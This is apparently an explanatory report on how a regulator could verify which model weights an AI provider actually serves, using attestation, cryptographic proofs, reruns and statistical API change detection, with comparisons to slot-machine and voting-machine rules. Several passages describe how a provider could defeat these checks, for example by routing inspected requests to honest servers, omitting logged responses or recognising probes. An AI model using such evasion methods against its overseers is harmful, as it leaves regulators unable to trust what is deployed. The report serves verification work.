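Physical access worries me more than either. KNOX assumes that nobody attacks the machine physically, but researchers have recently extracted secrets from TEEs by placing a device between the processor and its memory.

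A cloud customer can reasonably assume that the cloud company won't go that far. The AI Office can't make the same assumption about Alder, because Alder owns the machines and is also the company under inspection. If Alder extracted a signing key, it could sign any weight hash. FAR.AI's summary therefore recommends enclosures that prevent such attacks or at least record them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

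A cryptographic proof doesn't require trusted hardware. Alder commits to the weights once and later attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone can check that proof against the commitment. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose Alder claims that WX = Y, where each table has 8,192 rows and columns. Computing Y takes about 550 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

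W(Xr) = Yr

This takes about 200 million multiplications, and a wrong Y almost never passes if the numbers in r come from a large enough range. In a real proof the checker doesn't have W, so the proof also has to link the calculation to the committed weights. Proof systems for language models extend this kind of check to all layers, and use fixed tables for the steps that aren't multiplications.

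The largest model with a published proving time is apparently Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses roughly 17 billion of them for each token. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that proves answers from a four-bit version of this model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main figures:

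| Step | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, then valid for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| GPU time compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At FlashProve's average rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. But FlashProve reaches that rate in batches of 24 requests, so a user would wait three to four minutes for a proof.

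A FlashProve proof also covers less than a customer might expect. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that by default the proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most probable after the text so far. An optional policy checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words. A reply the provider has cut short also passes as a shorter reply.

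The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising for long replies, because the integer model and the 16-bit model disagreed on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one test. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would match completely only about once in 1,100 cases.

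To use such proofs for Finch, Alder would therefore have to serve the integer version and file its hash. It would also have to file the conversion program to connect the proof to the compute declaration. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve for Claude.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the random choices and where the model stops. On one GPU, it proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for about 6 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits open models, or auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

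*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to produce proofs for answers from unmodified floating-point services, which would remove the need for an integer version. The reported proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is still open. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so others need to check the claim.

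*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that gives less certainty about each answer. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by the older system zkLLM. A single check can easily miss a small deviation, but repeated checks are likely to catch one that persists. The provider also reveals the weights along each path, which makes the method awkward for a closed model.

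### Running the request again

An inspector who has the filed weights can do without a proof from the provider. Alder logs each request with its system prompt, settings and answer, and the inspector reruns a random selection on the filed weights. Checking one response in 10,000 adds about 0.01 per cent to the computation.

An honest rerun can produce a different text. As in training, rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and in a live service that order depends partly on how many requests the server processes together. The official's answer from Finch can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using it. Suppose the two most likely next words have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4009. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and because each word affects the ones that follow, the rest of the answer may change too. In models like Maverick, rounding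 can also send a token to a different part of the network.

The inspector can avoid this problem by feeding Alder's answer into the model and checking, word by word, whether the filed weights make each word probable enough given everything before it. If Alder chose words at random, she also needs the random seed. Her tolerance has to be wide enough to allow ordinary rounding differences but narrow enough to exclude other weights. A single word is weak evidence, since a four-bit copy of Finch would usually produce the same one.

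The model's internal activations contain more information. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, stores hashed features of these activations with each answer. A verifier who has the model can compute the same features and check that they match within a tolerance. A newer method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into short fingerprints. In a paper listed by the research programme MATS, Activation-DiFR detected four-bit quantisation from two output tokens with an AUC above 0.999. Given one honest and one quantised sample, it ranked the quantised one as more suspicious in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. It also needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than existing methods.

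This is a strong result for quantisation, but it doesn't show how well the method would distinguish the final Finch 2 from a checkpoint three weeks older. Alder could also compute the fingerprints with the filed weights and generate the answers with different ones. Doing so would save it no money, and it would still have to explain any answers that the filed weights would almost never produce.

The alternative is to make the service exactly repeatable. FAR.AI's summary mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg that overcomes the non-determinism, but gives no results. Solberg's integer model is repeatable by design, so an inspector could rerun it and compare the outputs bit for bit, but it loses some accuracy. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the 16-bit model at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two larger task benchmarks, integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored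 within 1.7 points of the originals, so users might hardly notice the difference.

The three methods require trust in different people:

| Method | Whom the official has to trust | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers and their handling of keys; anyone with physical access to the machines; the reviewers of the measured software | The provider |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof | The provider |
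| Recomputation | The inspector, and the provider to keep a complete log | The provider and the inspector |

The program that checks the proofs also needs some scrutiny. FlashProve has a slow verifier, which the team has proved correct in the formal language Lean, and a fast one for daily use. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

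### The traffic that nobody checked

With any of these methods, the official learns only which weights produced the responses she checks. Suppose Alder loads the filed weights on only 100 of its 1,000 servers. If it sends her requests to those 100 and everyone else's to the other 900, all her checks succeed. Baker and colleagues say a verifier also has to rule out undeclared uses of computing power, which they treat as a separate task from confirming that the declared uses are as described.

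If Alder attested every response, customers' software could check the signatures automatically and reject any answer without a valid one. Signing takes little enough compute to do this for every response. Alder could also attest the gateway that receives all requests for Finch and publish the gateway's code, so that anyone could confirm that it forwards requests only to servers with the filed weights. Neither measure protects customers who don't check, or those who reach Finch through another company's service.

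Checking every response by proof or rerun would cost too much, so the official needs a random sample of live traffic. Alder would first commit to the day's complete log, for example by lodging a Merkle root. The official would choose which responses to check only after that, because if Alder knew the sample in advance, it could prepare the right answers. If 1 per cent of the responses came from other weights, about 300 checks would give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For 0.1 per cent, she would need about 3,000. Even at 94 times the normal GPU time, proving one response in 10,000 would add less than 1 per cent to Alder's computing costs.

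Alder could leave the suspicious responses out of the log. Having Alder give users a signed receipt with each response could discourage this, because anyone whose receipt was missing from the log would have evidence of the omission. Users' conversations are private, though, so the inspection would have to take place on a secure machine or cover only users who had agreed to it.

An inventory of serving machines offers a check that doesn't depend on the log. Alder would list every server that runs Finch, including those of cloud partners, with the identity of each chip. Inspectors could compare the list with purchase records, power use, the machines they find on site, and sales. If Alder billed customers for 10 billion tokens a day and the listed servers could produce at most 8 billion, at least 2 billion must have come from somewhere else.

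The method is too coarse to detect a few hidden servers, and Alder could still load different weights on a listed server between inspections. Baker and colleagues also describe network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could add taps to existing machines, but nobody has yet shown that the taps work against a determined operator.

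### Hashes in model names and weights in escrow

One proposal combines several of these methods. Every deployed snapshot would carry a hash in its model identifier, and the provider would run it deterministically so that others could later replay its answers. The developer would run the system card tests inside a TEE, which would record the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation. The developer would also place a copy of the deployed weights in escrow with a third party, which would publish them under conditions fixed in advance, for example once public models exceeded them on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the weights and repeat the tests. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular answers to the secret weights.

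A hash in the identifier would let people check a provider's promise, provided the hash is long enough. If it had only eight characters, Alder would need about four billion attempts to find other weights whose identifier ends in the same eight characters, and a computer can make those attempts quickly by changing a few unimportant bits at the end of the last file. The identifier should therefore contain all 64 characters or point to a filing that does. Customers who used an alias would still get the full hash from an attested response.

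Attesting the test run would prevent the confusion over Mythos Preview, because the results would include the hash of the tested checkpoint. It wouldn't stop a developer from running the tests five times and publishing the best run. Preventing that would require the developer to register each run before it starts.

Publishing the weights is the most doubtful part. A competitor could study the architecture and build on the training that Alder paid for. Anyone could fine-tune the weights to stop the model refusing requests, and Alder could never withdraw them. The condition is also hard to apply, because somebody has to judge whether public models are more dangerous in every respect. A test may have missed an ability that matters.

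Theft is a risk even if nobody publishes the weights. Alder could reduce it by encrypting the escrowed copy so that several organisations have to unlock it together, but the risk rises when somebody loads the weights for a test. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that, even in NVIDIA's protected mode, weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory, protected only by access controls. The escrow agent's test machine would therefore need physical security as good as Alder's.

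Private escrow would be enough for checking a filing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes something similar for international agreements. Developers would commit all checkpoints and the software around the model to at least one independent body without revealing them. With the weights themselves in escrow, the official could still run her tests if Alder deleted its own copy or went bankrupt.

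## Detecting a change through the public API

Attestation, proofs and logs all need Alder's cooperation. Without it, the official can still send Finch the same prompts on two dates and test whether the answers differ more than chance would explain.

### The hypothesis and the noise

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, state the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

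H₀: θ₀ = θ₁

H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁

θ₀ stands for the model's parameters on the first date and θ₁ for those on the second. A test raises a false alarm if it rejects H₀ although nothing has changed. Its power is the share of real changes that it detects.

An official using the public API can't see the model's weights, so she has to compare its answers, which can change even when the weights don't. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. A good test would have flagged a change even if the weights were the same throughout, because it can reject only the hypothesis that the service gives the same distribution of answers as before.

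All APIs return text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints (each one model at one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. They got log-probabilities from 164 of them, or 23 per cent.

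Text varies from one request to the next because most services pick words at random. Log-probabilities don't depend on that choice, but they vary too, because the load on the machine and the type of GPU affect rounding. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" for two weeks in August 2025, the log-probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages. A test that demanded identical numbers would report a change almost every time, so all the usable methods compare samples:

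| Method | What the tester observes | What she compares it with | Requests to the API per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | The same API earlier | 10 |
| Border inputs | One token of text | The same API earlier | 15 |
| Model equality testing | Longer text | Reference weights, or the same API earlier | About 250 |
| Rank-based test | Longer text | Reference weights | 100 |
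| API-TAIL | Longer text | Reference weights | 200 |

### Tracking log-probabilities

For log-probability tracking, the official sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token of output, with the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates. She repeats this ten times on each date and computes

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of candidate token i on the two dates, and n is the number of candidates. Suppose Finch has only two candidates, with averages of −0.90 and −1.20 in March and −0.95 and −1.10 in April. S is then (0.05 + 0.10) ÷ 2, or 0.075.

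To check whether chance could easily produce an S of 0.075, she pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputes S. She repeats this 1,000 times. If only 4 of the splits give 0.075 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and she rejects H₀ at the 1 per cent level. This permutation test doesn't require a theory of how GPUs round, because it uses the responses to estimate how much S varies by chance.

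Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change such tests can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise, each in graded amounts. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared their method with two others. One of these asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other is model equality testing, which compares whole answers. An AUC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing:

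| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but the difference in cost is very large. The yearly costs assume one sample of each prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten samples of each prompt takes ten hours.

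Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1 per cent of a model's weights. The algebra questions could reliably detect deletion only when about 6 per cent of the weights were removed, and model equality testing only when half were. Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. LoRA adapters were harder to detect with every method because they change the model much less. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step.

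Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints at ten providers, for up to several months each, and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This fits the idea that most new labels in OpenAI's system_fingerprint field reflect changes too small to matter, although Ristea and Mavroudis collected those labels the following spring.

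Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method depends on a feature that providers can withdraw. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The test still works with this minimum, but each request costs more.

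### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin and colleagues' later method uses only the output text, so it also works on APIs that hide their log-probabilities. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more candidates for the first output token are practically tied in probability.

The method makes use of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If two tokens compete and the model's score for the first is higher by δ, the model picks the first with probability

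p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−δ/T))

where T is the temperature. With an exact tie, δ is 0 and p is 0.5 at any temperature. Now suppose a small update raises δ to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 0.5025, which would take a huge number of requests to notice. At 0.01 it rises to 0.73, and at 0.001 to more than 0.9999. A prompt that used to get two different answers now always gets the same one.

With an ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature makes a small change harder to detect, because one token leads clearly and the model still outputs it after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity of the best possible test falls to zero if one token leads, but grows without limit for almost every kind of change if several tokens are tied for the lead.

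Border inputs can be found by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. In theory, exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and hardware noise produce plenty of them. The noise that interferes with log-probability tracking is therefore useful here.

The official would then sample five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and later collect three new answers to each. She can't rely on one prompt, because when two answers are equally likely, three draws all agree in 2 × (1/2)³, or a quarter, of cases even if nothing has changed. If the draws were independent, the three answers would agree on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests. Chauvin and colleagues use a graded version of this idea. They measure how far each prompt's answers have moved from the reference and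 average the five distances.

On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. For detecting a single step of fine-tuning, the first method's AUC was 0.87. The false-alarm rate depends on how large a distance the tester chooses as the trigger for an alarm, so the AUC alone doesn't determine it.

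Of 131 commercial endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one border input. In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Two more changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts, a few days after Together AI redirected requests for the same model.

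The 131 endpoints don't represent the whole market, because Chauvin and colleagues left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average. They also couldn't test two endpoints at Amazon Bedrock, which hides the model's reasoning and therefore the first token it produces.

### Comparing a host with the published weights

If Alder published Finch's weights with a hash, other companies could host the model, and some might quantise it or add a system prompt. Users of a host's API couldn't detect this from the hash, but they could run their own copy of the model and compare its answers with the host's. This could also reveal that a host had altered the model from the start, which comparing the host's answers on two dates would miss.

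Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers from both sources and count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, they compute

D = A_PP + A_QQ − 2 × A_PQ

A_PP is the average agreement between two answers from the reference, A_QQ between two from the host, and A_PQ between one answer from each source. If the averages are 12, 14 and 11 positions, D is 4. If both sources run the same model in the same way, all three averages should be equal and D should be about zero.

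The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantised and watermarked models, using 25 prompts with ten answers each and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the published weights, counting both 32-bit and 16-bit versions as faithful. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as distant from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together AI, but the paper states that he did the work at Stanford and didn't share the results with any of the hosts before publication.

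Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the host, which makes the test look more like ordinary traffic. For each of 100 prompts, the tester generates 100 answers with her own copy. She scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens its words were, and notes where the host's answer falls among the 100. If the models are the same, its position r is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She then puts the n positions in order and measures how unevenly they are spread:

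ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

A large ω² means the host's answers cluster in part of the range, for example because its model more often chooses unlikely words. At the 5 per cent level, the test detected most four-bit versions fairly well when the host used them for most requests. It mostly missed eight-bit versions, and so did the rival tests.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the test on commercial hosts. They repeated it 500 times for each and compared it with the test by Gao and colleagues. The reference copy ran on an A6000 GPU. In the control rows, the same weights ran on an A100:

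| Model | Where it ran | Rank test found a difference | Equality test found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Control | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Control | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Hugging Face | 18.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Control | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |

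Zhu and colleagues count a detection rate above 50 per cent as a significant difference. Llama differed significantly at both hosts, but the test can't show whether the cause was quantisation, other software or something else. The controls should have been flagged about 5 per cent of the time, but the equality test exceeded that rate in every case. Changing the GPU alone may raise a test's false alarm rate above its stated level.

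The figure for Mistral was 100 per cent because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the figure fell to 21.1 per cent. No user would have cared about the missing space, but someone who read only the test result might have accused the host of swapping the model.

A researcher can also use an official API as the reference when the weights are secret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers from models labeled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from those of OpenAI's own API. The official could use the same approach if a cloud company sold Finch alongside Alder.

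### Substituting only some of the answers

A host can save money by sending one request in ten to a cheaper model. These few substitutions are easy to miss because answers also vary between honest hosts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test for this case. Their null hypothesis allows for legitimate configurations with different temperatures, penalties for repeated words, default system prompts and number formats.

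The tester sends 200 prompts and computes how surprising each answer is to her own copy of the model:

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) ÷ √(Σ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise under the model's probabilities at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of the surprise. A host that uses a different temperature makes all its answers a little more or less surprising, so the test first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores average about zero, then counts the answers with a z above 3.

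If the scores followed a bell curve, an honest host would average about 0.3 such answers in 200. Honest configurations produce more in practice, so Mei and colleagues set the limit between 5 and 8, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On 26 endpoints they classified as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent.

The median power was 99 per cent across 16 combinations of substitute, model and type of request when 10 per cent of the answers came from the substitute. The tests used simulated mixtures of real answers from the substitutes and locally generated answers from the advertised model. Under the same broad definition of honesty, the adapted rank and equality tests had no power. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU.

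The method was worst at detecting the substitute that matters most for a filing, the previous release of the same model. When a host mixed Qwen3.6-27B into a service for Qwen3.8-27B, the method's power to detect a 10 per cent substitution was between 33 and 69 per cent in three of the four settings. In the fourth, which used long answers from the developer's own platform, the power was practically zero, and using 400 requests didn't raise it. A host that mixed Finch 1 into its Finch 2 service might therefore go undetected.

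API-TAIL also doesn't check whether a host's weights match a published hash, because it accepts eight-bit and four-bit weights as legitimate. Hosts that used another four-bit format, FP4, passed almost every audit with short answers. One host that documents adding its own system prompt failed 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The test is useful to a customer who wants roughly the advertised model, but a regulator checking whether a host runs the exact files in the filing needs a narrower definition of a legitimate configuration.

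### Moonshot's checks on Kimi K2

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models and also sells access to them. After users noticed that Kimi K2 performed differently across hosts, Moonshot released a check for tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the check replays Moonshot's prompts on a host and compares how each answer ends, and any tool calls in it, with the results from Moonshot's own API.

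vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives Moonshot's results for 4,000 requests. Its standard service made 1,286 tool calls and its faster Turbo service 1,301, and every call had the correct format. An engineer then ran the published weights, fixed to one Git commit, with the serving software vLLM. The first results were so much worse that he called the performance broken.

The weight files were the published ones, so a hash would have matched. The engineer had no reason to sabotage his own test. A host acting in good faith could make the same mistake and serve the right weights incorrectly.

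In Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot says that wrong settings for choosing the next word caused a large share of the poor benchmark results users reported. It also tested various hosts and found widespread differences from its own API, but the post gives no results for individual hosts. Moonshot competes with these companies for customers, so independent results would be more convincing.

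Its newer check has six parts. One confirms that the host applies the required settings, and another is a long mathematics test meant to reveal quantisation damage that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is much more work than a statistical test, but the result is easier to use because it can identify a fault the host can fix, such as badly formatted tool calls, whereas a p-value gives little indication of what to fix.

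### False alarms

A 1 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a year has 8,760 hours. If the official tests Finch every hour, she should expect

8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 88

false alarms a year although nothing has changed. With 189 endpoints, as in the log-probability study, she would get more than 16,000.

She can reduce the number by repeating the test with new samples after each alarm and acting only if the repeats agree. If the tests are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01² with one repeat and 0.01³ with two. The last column of this table assumes 0.86 real changes per endpoint per year, the rate of suspected changes in the log-probability study, and a test that detects all of them:

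| Rule | False alarms per endpoint per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 88 | 1% |
| Two tests agree | 0.88 | 50% |
| Three tests agree | 0.009 | 99% |

Repeating the test adds little work, because she does it only after an alarm. It also reduces power, so a test that detects 90 per cent of changes would detect 73 per cent if it had to succeed three times in a row. This hardly matters for a lasting change, because she can test again an hour later.

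A larger problem is that the tests may not be independent. A busy evening can alter the rounding for hours, so three tests within ten minutes could all be wrong for the same reason. The official should spread the repeats over several days. She also can't go back to the first date for more samples, and an unrepresentative reference would affect every later comparison, so it makes sense to collect many more answers at the start than in each later test, as the border-input method does.

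Both studies of live endpoints used strict rules. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. In the border-input study, they required at least four days on either side of a change. These rules probably miss small or brief changes, but a regulator who intends to question a company should accept that.

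Repeating a test doesn't help against a systematic error. Gao and colleagues ran each test ten times at the 1 per cent level and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it. Chance alone would make an endpoint fail about once in 40 million cases, but a missing space at the start of every answer could still make all ten tests reject it.

### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Suppose the official's tests show a change in Finch on the night of 14 September and repeat tests over the next four days confirm it, but Alder's log has no entry for that week. The official can reasonably ask for the weight hashes, filter versions and software records from 13 to 15 September. The AI Office can demand such details under Article 91, whereas the providers that Chauvin and colleagues contacted could decline to give them.

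The records might show that Alder had replaced the weights, or that it had moved Finch to new GPUs, which would leave both the compute declaration and the weight hash correct. The alarm alone can't distinguish between these cases or identify which weights are running now.

Detecting a change through the API does not show that the change was material. A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect many changes that no user would notice. The size of the statistical distance between the two versions' outputs is also a poor guide. Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on programming tasks. The official would need to repeat the relevant safety tests to find out whether the results in the filing still apply.

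She learns even less if a test raises no alarm. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns against treating a passed equality test as certifying that the provider is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A new filter for requests about cyberattacks would not change the answer to "x", even if it made the filed safety results out of date. A provider could also defeat any of these tests by recognising the probes and treating them differently from ordinary requests.

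The official should therefore start monitoring on the day Alder releases a version. She would then have a reference from the period the filing describes, and any later alarm would give her a date for which to request records.

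## Regulated software whose approval is tied to a hash or version number

A gaming inspector can check in person whether a slot machine still contains the program that a laboratory tested, whereas an official who monitors Finch from outside can at best notice a change and ask Alder about it. Regulators of voting machines, cars and medical software must also link an approval to the software in use, and they have chosen different identifiers to do this.

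### Slot machines

A manufacturer needs Nevada's approval before it distributes a gaming device, except for a field test. It normally takes the device to an independent laboratory first. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires the laboratory's report to give the version numbers, the configuration tested and the SHA-1 hash of every applicable file "as they would appear post-installation". SHA-1 is an older hash function with a 160-bit result. Specifying the installed files avoids the ambiguity in the G7's list for AI systems.

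The laboratory also attests that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as the version it tested. The manufacturer pays for the work, but the laboratory may not have a financial interest in any manufacturer or help to design a machine. The Board can enter the laboratory's premises at any time. The laboratory must keep all documents from the submission and the tests, though it can hand them to the Board if it closes.

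The manufacturer files the mathematics of every paytable and, for a modification, an explanation of each change in technical and lay terms. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026) prohibit substituting version control logs for this explanation. Under such a rule, Alder couldn't submit its Git history instead of explaining its changes.

Once on the casino floor, a gaming machine compares its programs with the approved ones whenever someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door, and it stops working if the check fails. An inspector can also request a hash. In Missouri, the machine must return it within 20 minutes, without a restart, through a port the inspector can reach without opening the logic compartment (*Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192*).

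The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) require machines to support both plain SHA-1 and HMAC, which mixes a key into the hash. If the inspector picks a new key each time, a tampered machine can't replay a stored hash. But the inspector then can't check the result against the filed hash alone and needs the approved file or a trusted device that holds it. A tampered machine could also store the approved file and hash that instead of the software it is running, so Nevada has machines search their alterable storage for programs that don't belong there.

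Some games run partly on a server, which makes them more like a hosted AI model. The server must check its own programs at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. It also logs the date, component and reason for each software change. Nobody can get administrator access alone. In Ontario, *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server*, from the provincial gaming regulator AGCO, adds that an independent device or program must be able to check the server's critical software, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the server's own report. AGCO also requires machines to send their hashes to a central monitoring system on request.

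Nevada defines a modification more precisely than any of the rules for AI models. The definition includes every change to a control program, the software that affects whether a wager wins or loses, such as the random number generator. It excludes new artwork, unless players need it to understand the game, and swapping a component for one that the state has already approved. Modifications need written approval in advance, except that in an emergency the Board's chair can approve one orally to stop cheating or a malfunction. The manufacturer then has 15 days to file the paperwork.

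Many jurisdictions base their rules on GLI-11, a standard for casino machines published by the testing company Gaming Laboratories International. The company released the third version after consulting regulators and manufacturers (Gaming Laboratories International, 2016). Maine, for example, adopted the standard among the technical requirements for its bingo devices, according to the Maine Gambling Control Unit's *Appendix A*. The company has a commercial interest in the standard because it makes its money testing machines against such rules.

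SHA-1, which the gaming rules use, has a known weakness. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest manufacturer could in principle prepare two programs with the same hash, then give one to the laboratory and the other to casinos. HMAC with a fresh key should expose this substitution, but a new filing rule for AI models should use SHA-256 from the start.

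A matching hash also can't show that the approved program behaves as expected. For games of skill, Nevada adds a check on behaviour. After every 10,000 games, the machine calculates the share of wagers it has paid back. If this differs from the theoretical share by more than 4 percentage points three times in a row, the machine has to stop. For example, a machine with a theoretical payback of 92 per cent would stop after three consecutive results below 88 per cent.

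### Voting machines

In the federal certification of US voting machines, the regulator receives the software itself as well as its hashes. The central step is the trusted build, in which the source code becomes an executable program under supervision, so that nobody can substitute other code between the review and the release. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023), the laboratory must deposit the following in the Commission's repository before final certification:

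- the source code used for the build, with its file hashes;
- a detailed description of the build environment, including its setup and configuration;
- the executable code;
- the documentation that shows the system meets the requirements.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has a reference copy of the certified system, so it doesn't have to ask the manufacturer for one if someone questions an installed system years later. The Commission's *Testing & Certification Program Manual, Version 2.0* also requires the manufacturer to create tools for identifying the certified system. Election officials can use these tools to compare the hashes of installed files with those from the trusted build.

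A manufacturer that modifies a certified system must return to the Commission. The Commission processes engineering change orders for changes such as a security patch or a replacement for an obsolete commercial part. Because a patch changes the system's files, officials also need new reference hashes, or they will mistake an approved patch for tampering.

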